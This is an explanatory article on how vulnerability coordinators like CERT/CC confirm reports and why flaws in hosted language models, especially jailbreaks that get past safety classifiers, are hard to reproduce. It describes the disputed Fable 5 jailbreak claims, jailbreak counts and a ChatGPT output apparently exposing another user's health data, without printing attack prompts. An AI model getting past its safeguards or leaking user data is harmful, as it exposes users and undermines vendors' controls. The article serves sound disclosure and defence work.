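# How a neutral coordinator can confirm reports of flaws in AI models that behave unpredictably

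## How a coordinator checks a vulnerability report

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. A person or organisation, called the reporter, finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use. The reporter tells the vendor, the company that makes the product, and gives it time to prepare a fix before the public hears of the problem. Many cases involve only these two parties. A third party, the coordinator, can step in between them if the vendor doesn't answer, the reporter fears a lawsuit, or the same flaw affects many companies' products at once.

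Many coordinators are computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). CERT/CC's *Coordinator* defines a CSIRT as a service organisation that receives and responds to reports of security incidents, usually for a defined group such as a company, a research network or a country. A national CSIRT has its government's recognition for this work but may not be part of the government. Larger vendors often run a similar team for their own products, called a product security incident response team, but it represents the vendor.

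CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988. It publishes its working rules in unusual detail, many of them in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name one CSIRT as coordinator, a "trusted intermediary" that either side may call on. Its listed tasks are finding and contacting the companies concerned, helping reporters, negotiating dates and managing flaws that affect several parties. The list does not include checking whether a report is true, although the CSIRT must ensure "diligent follow-up action".

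### From report to vulnerability note

In an ordinary case from November 2026, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, its form of public advisory, titled *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026). The note concerns programs that pack, unpack or run files on Apple computers. Several of them let users specify files that the program must leave alone, and enforced this by comparing file names byte for byte. But Apple's file system treats some different spellings, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same name. An attacker could use the other spelling to get past the exclusion and, in some of the programs, overwrite a protected file.

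A vulnerability report to CERT/CC starts with a web form. CERT/CC prefers that reporters contact the vendor first, and it typically answers requests for help within 24 to 48 hours. It often turns away reports with a low severity score, which in practice includes flaws in software that few people use, and reports that lack a demonstration of the flaw or a proposed fix. It also declines some good reports because its staff lack time. Whether or not CERT/CC accepts the report, the reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

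The analyst next checks whether the flaw would be within the coordinator's scope if everything in the report were true. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* puts this check before any testing, because the coordinator doesn't need to judge whether an out-of-scope report is credible. A team that serves one government agency can pass a report about another organization's product to a better-placed coordinator. Reports of bugs with no security consequence are also out of scope.

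The coordinator then validates the report by establishing that its claims are true. CERT/CC treats a report as an assertion and expects the analyst to replicate its main claims. Sometimes a short description or a few lines of code is enough. Harder cases need a test environment, and CERT/CC advises vendors to give their analysts virtual machines (simulated computers that they can reset at will), a test network and debugging tools. An analyst who cannot reproduce the flaw should promptly tell the reporter exactly what they tried and put the case on hold while waiting for more detail. If the conditions are too hard to recreate, the analyst may weigh the reporter's reputation against the seriousness of the claim. An analyst who rejects a report should give the reporter a summary of the analysis and a chance to appeal.

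After accepting a report, CERT/CC tries to contact the vendor and asks it to determine whether the report is accurate. If the vendor replies, the two work on a fix and warn "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the affected code. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and goes ahead with publication.

Meanwhile, the flaw is under embargo. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a flaw to the public 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's guidance for reporters counts from the first attempt to reach the vendor, but this should make little difference because CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as it can. CERT/CC shortens the period if there is evidence that attackers already use the flaw, and lengthens it if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not help much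 because large organisations already find 45 days tough, and that without a deadline, people who find flaws tend to publish them on their own to pressure the vendor.

The limit is a target, and CERT/CC can publish later. In the file-name case, it notified Apple on 20 May 2026, contacted other vendors as late as 26 June, and published on 16 November, 180 days after notifying Apple.

The vendor and the reporter usually see a draft one or two weeks before publication. The flaw also receives a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same problem. The finished note gives each vendor a status of "Affected", "Not Affected" or "Unknown". According to an older CERT/CC guidance page, "Affected" requires strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge or the vendor's own acknowledgement, while CERT/CC accepts a vendor's claim to be "Not Affected" unless strong evidence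 contradicts it. Vendors may also add a statement, which CERT/CC prints even when it disagrees. Apache Commons, a project that maintains shared Java code, did so in the file-name case. It rejected the report and argued that any fault would lie in programs built on its code. CERT/CC printed the rejection and left the project's status at "Unknown". A coordinator can therefore publish while the parties still dispute the facts, but it needs its own reason to believe the report.

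### The credibility rule

CERT/CC has a written rule for that ground. An analyst may treat a report as credible if either of these holds:

1. the vendor confirms that the vulnerability exists;
2. an analyst who is neither the reporter nor the vendor confirms it independently.

Confirmation from either the vendor or an independent analyst is enough. The coordinator can accept the vendor's confirmation without running its own test, since a company rarely admits to a flaw it does not have. The rule's wording does not require the independent analyst to work for the coordinator, so a university group or another CSIRT could supply the confirmation. The rule also has no clause for a vendor's denial. If the vendor denies the flaw, the report needs independent confirmation, which is sufficient despite the vendor's objection.

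If neither confirmation is available, the analyst weighs the signs for and against the report. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* lists six signs in favour and eighteen against. A report is more credible if it specifies what is affected, includes enough detail or code to reproduce the flaw, describes how an attack would work, suggests ways to limit the harm, and estimates the impact fairly accurately. It is less credible if it is vague about products and versions, depends on conditions that almost never occur, consists of raw output from a testing tool, or tries to sell the recipient something. A reporter's history of poor reports also counts against the report, as do doubts among the analyst's colleagues. Bad grammar does not, because many reporters write in a second language. CERT/CC holds that the signs can't be measured on a common scale, so the analyst cannot add them up into a score.

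The coordinator checks only whether the vulnerability exists. A report can be credible even if the reporter is wrong about the damage the flaw could do, although wilder claims of damage call for more scepticism.

Throughout, the analyst presumes that the report is credible and looks for reasons to disqualify it. CERT/CC would rather do "a bit of extra work on a bad report" now and then than reject a legitimate one. Accepting a bad report wastes some hours, and the vendor will probably catch the error in its own check, but rejecting a good report may leave the flaw in place with nobody working on it. A reporter who cannot reach the vendor either may well publish alone. This approach makes sense as long as the extra work stays small, which it usually does for ordinary software.

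### What "neutral" means

The second reason for the rule depends on who confirms the report, and so on what makes a coordinator neutral. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Coordination Decisions* starts from the fact that coordinators neither supply nor deploy the vulnerable component. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests a coordinator as a "neutral third party" for reporters who want to approach a vendor known for retaliation or threats of legal action. A coordinator that is neutral in this sense is independent of both the vendor and the reporter. It did not make the product or find the flaw, and it should have no stake in which of them is right.

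A coordinator can be neutral and still have a funder or ties to a government. The Department of Homeland Security pays for CERT/CC's guidance work, and the Department of Defense sponsors the federally funded research centre that houses CERT/CC, as CERT/CC (2025) discloses. CERT/CC exchanges case information with reporters and vendors on a platform called *VINCE*, whose sign-in page has carried the line "Sponsored by CISA", after the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA also ran its own cases on VINCE until 17 September 2026, when it moved to a successor that it manages itself, as Poireault reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). European law lets a CSIRT sit inside a government authority.

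Such ties can matter even though they do not make a coordinator favor the reporter or the vendor. CERT/CC's disclosure policy lists sponsors among the trusted parties who may learn of a flaw before the public does, and a government that funds a coordinator may also be the vendor's customer or regulator. Anyone who relies on the coordinator's finding has reason to ask who funds the coordinator, as well as whether it is independent of the reporter and the vendor.

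### Why a hosted language model does not fit the rule

The credibility rule works best for a product that an analyst can obtain and keep unchanged. One of the programs in the file-name case was setuptools, which packages Python software. Its flaw affected versions before 83.0.0. An analyst can install an earlier version on a virtual machine, follow the reporter's steps, and find a file in the package that should have been excluded. With version 83.0.0, the package should not contain that file. A second analyst who repeats the test on the same versions next year should get the same result.

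A language model, by contrast, consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the vendor sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software selects one, usually partly at random, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The starting passage, called the prompt, contains the user's request and often instructions from the vendor that the user never sees.

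Some vendors publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of such an "open-weight" model. Other vendors keep the weights on their own servers, and outsiders reach the model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send prompts and receive text.

A model flaw is unwanted behaviour that comes from the trained model or its safeguards, not from an ordinary programming error. A common example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards and gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. Some safeguards are trained into the model, and others are safety classifiers, separate automated systems that block requests or outputs they flag as harmful.

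Suppose a reporter sends a coordinator a jailbreak for a hosted model, but the model refuses when the analyst enters the same prompt. With setuptools, a failure to reproduce would point to a mistake in the report or a difference in set-up, and the analyst could check the differences one at a time. Here the reporter may be wrong, the flaw may appear in only one trial out of twenty, or the vendor may have changed the model or a classifier since the report arrived. CERT/CC notes that software-as-a-service companies can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly. This helps users, but it can also remove the flaw before a coordinator has seen it. The analyst can't install the old version or attach a debugger. If the model has open weights, the analyst can keep a copy, but the flaw may still appear in only some trials.

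The fallback test is also less reliable for AI models, because an honest and accurate report of a model flaw can look like a poor one. CERT/CC counts vagueness about the affected version against a report, but the user of a hosted model may have no way of knowing exactly which version answered. CERT/CC also treats a claim of dire impact from a flaw that was trivial to find as a bad sign, unless the reporter applied a completely new method, but a jailbreak may be a few sentences of plain English. CERT/CC has already published a note on a weakness common to a whole class of machine-learning systems, and it expects that the disclosure process will have to adapt.

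Independent confirmation is hard to get and the indicators are unreliable, so the coordinator relies mostly on the vendor's confirmation. But the vendor is one of the two parties the coordinator is supposed to be neutral between. When a flaw shows only in some runs of a model that the coordinator cannot keep unchanged, how much it can confirm for itself depends on how many trials it can run and what access it has. It must either accept the vendor's word on the rest or leave it open.

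## The four claims inside a report of a model flaw

When an analyst writes "we reproduced it" about a hosted model, the analyst is making four claims, and a coordinator needs different evidence for each. Seeing the output once doesn't show which model ran, whether it will do the same tomorrow, or which instruction it ignored. These questions don't arise when an analyst reproduces a flaw in setuptools.

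| Claim | What the reporter asserts | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | This model produced the output. | The vendor's server records, a copy of the conversation on the vendor's own site, or a full API response that names the model. A screenshot is weak evidence. |
| Recurrence | The model will produce it again. | Fresh trials under stated conditions, with a count of the failures as well as the successes. |
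| Violation | The output breaks a rule that the vendor has stated or implied. | The vendor's description of the model, its terms of use, or its answer to a direct question. |
| Consequence | The output gives someone a harmful ability or exposes real data. | For an ability, a specialist's comparison with what people can already get elsewhere. For data, a match with real records. |

An analyst with an ordinary account can test recurrence without help, though grading errors can affect the result. Testing the other claims often requires the vendor's records or a specialist's judgement.

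### Each claim can hold without the next

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, about the problems of ageing adults. It replied that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Google as saying that the response "violated our policies". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* links to the conversation on Google's own site, which is better evidence of origin than a screenshot because the student could not easily have altered it. This one conversation was enough to establish origin and violation, but not whether the behaviour would recur. Google also said that it had acted to prevent similar outputs, so a coordinator who asked the same questions a week later and got a polite answer would have learned very little.

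A behaviour can also recur without breaking a rule. For example, a reporter might find a technique that makes Anthropic's model, Claude, print its system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) in every trial. But Anthropic wrote in a 2026 post on its safeguards that it does not intend to prevent this and that it publishes the prompts itself.

The same post gives an example of a violation without a consequence. It proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and applies it to an imaginary model that someone has jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of Java software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same behavior from the model rates 0 today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

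A flaw can also have consequences even if it happens only once. For example, a model that prints a real patient's record has exposed that record. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe a range from failures that a vendor cannot accept even once to failures that matter only in large numbers. A report of one message that a spam filter missed is of little use, because everyone expects the filter to miss some, but an easy method for getting any message past it is worth reporting. A coordinator should therefore decide early whether a report needs to show that the flaw recurs.

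### Origin: the Fable 5 jailbreak claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with safety classifiers for high-risk subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Shortly afterwards Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Pliny's claim that a prompting method involving several agents had drawn out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

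Anthropic replied that this was no jailbreak, and its reasons address different claims. On origin, it said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the posted outputs. On consequence, it said that the outputs Fable 5 did produce contained only general information from public sources. On violation, it argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model to carry on after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. This argument relies on a narrower meaning of "jailbreak" than the usual one. Anthropic did not deny recurrence, and other people can presumably reproduce a weakness that nearly all models share. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting dangerous content past the safeguards.

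Outsiders could test part of this reply by looking elsewhere for the information in the posted outputs. They could not test the statement about origin, because only Anthropic had the server records. SecurityWeek did not report which outputs Anthropic meant or how the company knew, and it included no response from Pliny on this point.

An honest reporter could easily attribute an answer to the wrong model, so the statement need not be an accusation of forgery. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, could answer in place of Fable 5 when a classifier flagged the prompt. This confused professional testers too, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out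 which model they had been testing. A screenshot of the answer alone would not show that entry.

The risk of mistaking Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's was greatest on the subjects that jailbreak reports tend to concern. According to The Batch's article, the independent tester Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. This implies that Opus 4.8 gave about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

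A reporter who uses the API can offer better evidence than a screenshot. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes, a flagged request comes back as a refusal, and another model answers only if the caller has arranged for it. The response names the model that wrote it, and usually marks the point where one model took over from another. There are traps even here:

- If the text arrives piece by piece and the classifier blocks it halfway, Opus 4.8 may continue from Fable 5's unfinished answer. The start of the response will already have named Fable 5.
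- After one such switch, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. These answers carry no marker, so the analyst has to check the model's name and the usage record.

A later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers of this kind, so the problem did not end with Fable 5.

The simplest test for a coordinator is to send the prompt through the API without setting up a second model, and to save the whole response. Any answer should then come from Fable 5. This establishes where the coordinator's output came from, which may be all the case needs, but not where the reporter's came from. A dishonest reporter could edit a saved response, but it includes an identification number that the vendor could look up. The coordinator should ask the vendor soon. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep prompts and outputs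 for 30 days, and if it deletes them then, the record will be gone before CERT/CC's usual 45 days are over.

Counts of successful jailbreaks need the same check. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems and offers a testing tool, tried its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 at release. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Because so many jailbreaks work on Opus 4.8, a test in which it answered in place of Fable 5 could wrongly count its failures as Fable 5's. Hall doesn't say what 0DIN counted as "working" or whether it checked which model had answered. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the result. A coordinator can test the 11 jailbreaks, but they don't confirm anyone's report.

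### Violation: what the vendor wanted the model to do

After confirming that a model produced an output, the coordinator still has to determine whether the output shows a flaw. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is the model's stated purpose, including its intended uses, its audience and how well it should perform. Scope covers what the vendor did and did not design the model to do, and the limitations the vendor already knows about. The vendor would state both in a model card, a document that describes a model to its users.

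A good card makes some disputes easy to settle. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor states that its malware detector misses one malicious file in ten. A single missed file is consistent with that rate, so a reporter has to show a higher one, such as half of all malicious files, to establish a flaw. Because the violation depends on a rate, the coordinator has to establish recurrence first. If a language model's card states that the model has no protections against manipulative prompts, a prompt that manipulates it reveals no flaw under this definition.

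The answer can also depend on which product the reporter tested. The card for a language model may list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for a chat service built on that model includes a promise that a filter blocks it. The same hateful sentence would then be a flaw in the service but expected behaviour in the bare model.

Anthropic published a fairly detailed statement of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do. It sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. According to the statement, the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones. A reporter who gets one of these harmless requests past the classifiers has evaded a block but obtained nothing Anthropic wants to withhold. An analyst who checks only whether the block held would wrongly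 call this a violation.

One of Anthropic's rules is hard for an analyst to apply. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. To judge whether an output breaks this rule, the analyst has to know what those models can easily find, which may change when a new model is released.

Other vendors state much less. Cattell and colleagues called the card for Mistral, a model released for others to build on, "quite sparse and incomplete" for their purposes. If a vendor has stated neither intent nor scope, a coordinator still has several options.

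The coordinator can check what the vendor said it expected of the model before the report arrived, in advertising, terms of use and the rules of any bug-bounty programme (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws). The model's refusals are also evidence. If it refuses a plain request but grants the same request in disguise, the vendor presumably wanted it to refuse both. But this inference can fail. Fable 5, for example, refused to review some code for security problems and then agreed to fix it, and the security expert Katie Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison 2026).

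The coordinator can also ask the vendor whether it intends the model to behave this way. The answer supplies the missing rule, at least for this case, and can go in the vendor's statement in the vulnerability note. But the vendor would be writing the rule after seeing the complaint, and may say it always intended the behaviour because that answer is convenient. The coordinator therefore has good reason to search the older documents first.

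Cattell and colleagues go further for general-purpose models, which people use in ways that no card covers. Under their "common use" clause, a vendor would add a use to the card once enough people had adopted it. A panel of independent adjudicators would hear disputed cases. If a report fell outside the stated intent, the panel would ask whether the use was common and how severe and widespread the harm was, then consult the vendor. It could decide that the public should know about a problem outside the model's scope. The paper doesn't set a threshold for "common", and the vendor would probably hold the usage figures. But a coordinator without a panel can still use the principle behind it, that the vendor "should not have sole authority over the recognition of an issue", especially if nobody else can verify it.

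If none of this produces a rule, the coordinator can publish what it has established about the other claims and add that the vendor has stated no rule. This may be enough when the problem is obvious without a model card, such as when a chatbot shows one customer another customer's medical file.

### Consequence: the ChatGPT report on Bugcrowd

Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, believes that this happened to him. He reported it to OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug-bounty programmes. Uzonyi (2026) writes in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* that he was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. The information appeared to include another person's health records.

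A reviewer closed Uzonyi's first report as "Not reproducible", saying it contained too little information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a related report, insisting that the data was real, and the reviewers marked it as a duplicate. He filed a third with "URGENT" in the title. Bugcrowd and OpenAI then reopened the closed report. They told him that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, and Uzonyi received $2,000 and a rating of P1, or critical.

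It is less clear whether the patient was real. Uzonyi writes in his paper's abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data as another user's. But in his chronology, which he reconstructed from Bugcrowd's activity log, he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The chronology is safer to rely on because it follows the record of the exchange. The award doesn't settle the question, since a vendor may pay well for a fault that could expose data without finding that it did. OpenAI thus accepted that ChatGPT had produced the output and that something had gone wrong, but did not confirm that anyone's data had been exposed.

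More prompting could not have shown whether the record Uzonyi saw was leaked or invented. A language model can write plausible text that has no basis in fact, including a convincing medical record for a patient who never existed. A model that receives an empty prompt by mistake may still write a fluent answer, which can look like a reply to somebody else's question. If an analyst had repeated Uzonyi's prompts a hundred times and the record never came back, the original could still have been either an invention or a leak that depended on what another user was doing at that moment. If the record had come back, the model might have been repeating a real record or inventing the same one again.

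Uzonyi offers two possible explanations for a real leak, and neither depends on his prompt alone. The first is that the service confused two users' stored results. AI services save computing power by storing intermediate results and reusing them when the same text comes up again, so a mix-up could make the model continue from someone else's text. The second is that the service may have searched uploaded files for relevant passages and failed to restrict the search to Uzonyi's own files. He did not run tests to tell these apart, and OpenAI has not published the cause. Either would be a programming error in the software around the model, not a model flaw in the strict sense, but an outsider could not have known this from the output.

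OpenAI, however, could check what had happened. If it had kept the necessary records, it could see what text the model had received before answering and whether any of it came from another account. It could also search its stored files and conversations for the passages in Uzonyi's report. A match on distinctive details would show that the data was real. If the model had received nothing from another account and the passages matched nothing in storage, the model had probably invented them. Uzonyi suspects that OpenAI made such a check, but he presents this as his own inference.

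He recommends that bug-bounty programmes send every report of exposed personal data to someone who can read the logs before anyone closes it as not reproducible. He would also treat specific, consistent details in the output as a reason to check, which is sensible as long as they aren't taken as proof. Coherence by itself proves little because models are good at inventing coherent details, although he thinks they would rarely manage it.

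A coordinator does not have OpenAI's logs. It can sometimes compare the output with public sources, for example if the text contains a company's accounts, but a patient's record is not public, and asking others about the patient would spread the data further. The coordinator can instead ask the vendor whether any text in a specific conversation, at a specific time, came from another account, which is more precise than asking whether the vendor can reproduce the output. The vendor may prefer not to answer, because a real leak of health data can oblige it to notify people. If the vendor replies only that it has validated and fixed an issue, the coordinator can publish that but must list the exposure of real data as unconfirmed.

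## Why the same prompt can give different results

A prompt that worked for the reporter may get a refusal when the coordinator tries it, even if the vendor has not changed the model. This can happen because the software picks words partly at random, because the two prompts differed slightly, or because the model also received text that neither person typed.

### Sampling and temperature

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest word. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose a user has sent a harmful request and the model has three candidates for the first word of its reply. With invented numbers, the chances are:

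| First word | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 100% | 99.2% | 90% | 69.1% |
| "Sure" | 0% | 0.8% | 8% | 20.6% |
| "That" | 0% | under 0.1% | 2% | 10.3% |

At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0 the formula breaks down, so the software always picks the most likely word. Later words build on the first, so a reply that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to comply. In this example, the reply opens with "Sure" in about one trial in twelve at temperature 1, but in fewer than one in a hundred at temperature 0.5. An analyst who lowers the temperature to get more consistent results could easily miss a flaw that ordinary users run into every day.

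Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a request. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open-weight models, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random selection) at each of four temperatures. A grader model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got replies with different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels on the five replies differed for 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

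The disagreement was concentrated in certain subjects. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Larsen suggests that responses vary more where the boundary of harm is unclear. None of these requests included a jailbreak. A jailbreak is meant to push a model from refusal towards compliance, so its results may well vary more.

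Outsiders often can't choose the temperature. For Fable 5 it must be 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud customers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A tester who requests temperature 0 there could unknowingly record a setting that was never applied.

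Fable 5 also writes out reasoning before it answers, and users cannot switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the model determines how much it reasons, and users can adjust only a general effort level. The model picks each word of that reasoning partly at random, and each pick can change the answer.

Some vendors have let users fix the seed, which should make the software repeat the same random choices. When OpenAI offered this option, it promised only a "best effort" and returned a code called a fingerprint so that users could notice changes in the system running the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that answers could still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint matched. OpenAI also seems to be phasing out the option. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users on OpenAI's forum noted that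 the company had marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random choices, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A language model's calculations contain an enormous number of such sums. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change.

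*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the timing of calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) is mostly not why the order of the additions changes from one request to the next. Many engineers had blamed the GPUs that run these models because a GPU does many calculations at once, and these may finish in an unpredictable order. But the lab repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

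The lab traced the variation to how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with demand. The software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the hardware fully used. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user cannot see.

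To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It collected 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

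The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. The new version is slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the new version, or 42 after some improvement.

A change from refusing to complying would matter to a coordinator, unlike a difference such as "Queens" versus "New York City". Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for such changes by sending the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. In the first test, on three small models, an automated grader flagged a changed result in 0.51 percent of the safety cases. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were grader errors,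 such as treating a reworded refusal as something else. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, although it depends on one person's reading.

In another part of the study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed to change. The result changed in 22 of them with standard software and in none with software that fixes the order of the additions. Server load can therefore turn a refusal into compliance, but it rarely does, at least in small models.

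Larsen's figures for temperature 0 are much higher, with between 5 and 12 percent of requests receiving more than one label. Part of the gap probably comes from grading. Larsen used a third label for partial answers, which gives a grader more ways to be inconsistent, and traced at least 9 of one model's 81 changes to the grader alone. An analyst who gets two different results at temperature 0 should read both outputs before concluding that the model behaved differently.

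Running conditions may affect larger models that reason at length more than they affect Kadadekar's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models under 12 combinations of these conditions. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU could change the answers considerably. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference near the start could lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

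Later remedies slow the service less. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes one called LLM-42, which generates text, checks it, and redoes any part that fails the check. The slowdown is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact repetition, so a vendor could in principle offer this for a coordinator's tests without slowing down everyone else. But it would remove only the differences that come from arithmetic. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, fixing the seed deals with random sampling and fixing the arithmetic deals with batching, so a test at temperature 1 needs both to give the same text twice.

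With an open-weight model, a coordinator can arrange both on its own machines. With a hosted model it usually can't, so it should not expect to reproduce the reporter's text word for word. It can instead describe the behaviour that counts as the flaw and record how often that behaviour appears.

### Small changes to the prompt

Sometimes the analyst gets a different result because they sent a different prompt, even if the difference looks trivial. In the best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same and changed only the prompt's formatting, such as the spacing, the capital letters and the characters between its parts. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM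 Evals* (2025) found that replacing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could change accuracy by 30 points.

Rewording a prompt had large effects too. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 45 points lower with the worst wording than with the best, according to a survey of earlier research in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

Newer models can be much steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with either no instructions, instructions to act as an expert, or a prescribed format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. But these models got nearly everything right, which left little room for the wording to matter. A law school test also gives a model no reason to refuse.

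Refusals can still depend heavily on wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the certain outcome came first. Two slightly older Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. A safety filter produced the refusals without an explanation, so the testers couldn't investigate the cause. A reporter and a coordinator who listed the options in different orders would have reached opposite conclusions about the model, and each could have consistently reproduced their own result. Reports of model flaws often depend on whether a model refuses, so this result is a better guide to what a coordinator will encounter than the law school scores.

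This makes a paraphrased or shortened report risky to test. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt also affects which task the model infers, so a new wording can suggest a different task. A reporter may summarise a long prompt to save the analyst's time, or a web form may automatically remove line breaks and replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. An analyst may sensibly swap a dangerous subject for a harmless one, but the safety classifier may then have nothing to detect, and the test would cover only the model's own training to refuse.

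If a paraphrase produces the reported behaviour, the flaw does not depend on the exact wording, but if the paraphrase fails, the original prompt might still produce it. It therefore makes sense for the coordinator to try the original first, character for character, and to ask for it if the report contains only a summary.

### Conditions the two parties may not share

Copying a prompt exactly may not reproduce everything the model receives. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website, but the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. A reporter using the API and a coordinator using the website could therefore get completely different results and both describe them accurately. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs through the API, and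 in 3 of 20 when the researchers tested it again.

Several conditions can differ without either party noticing:

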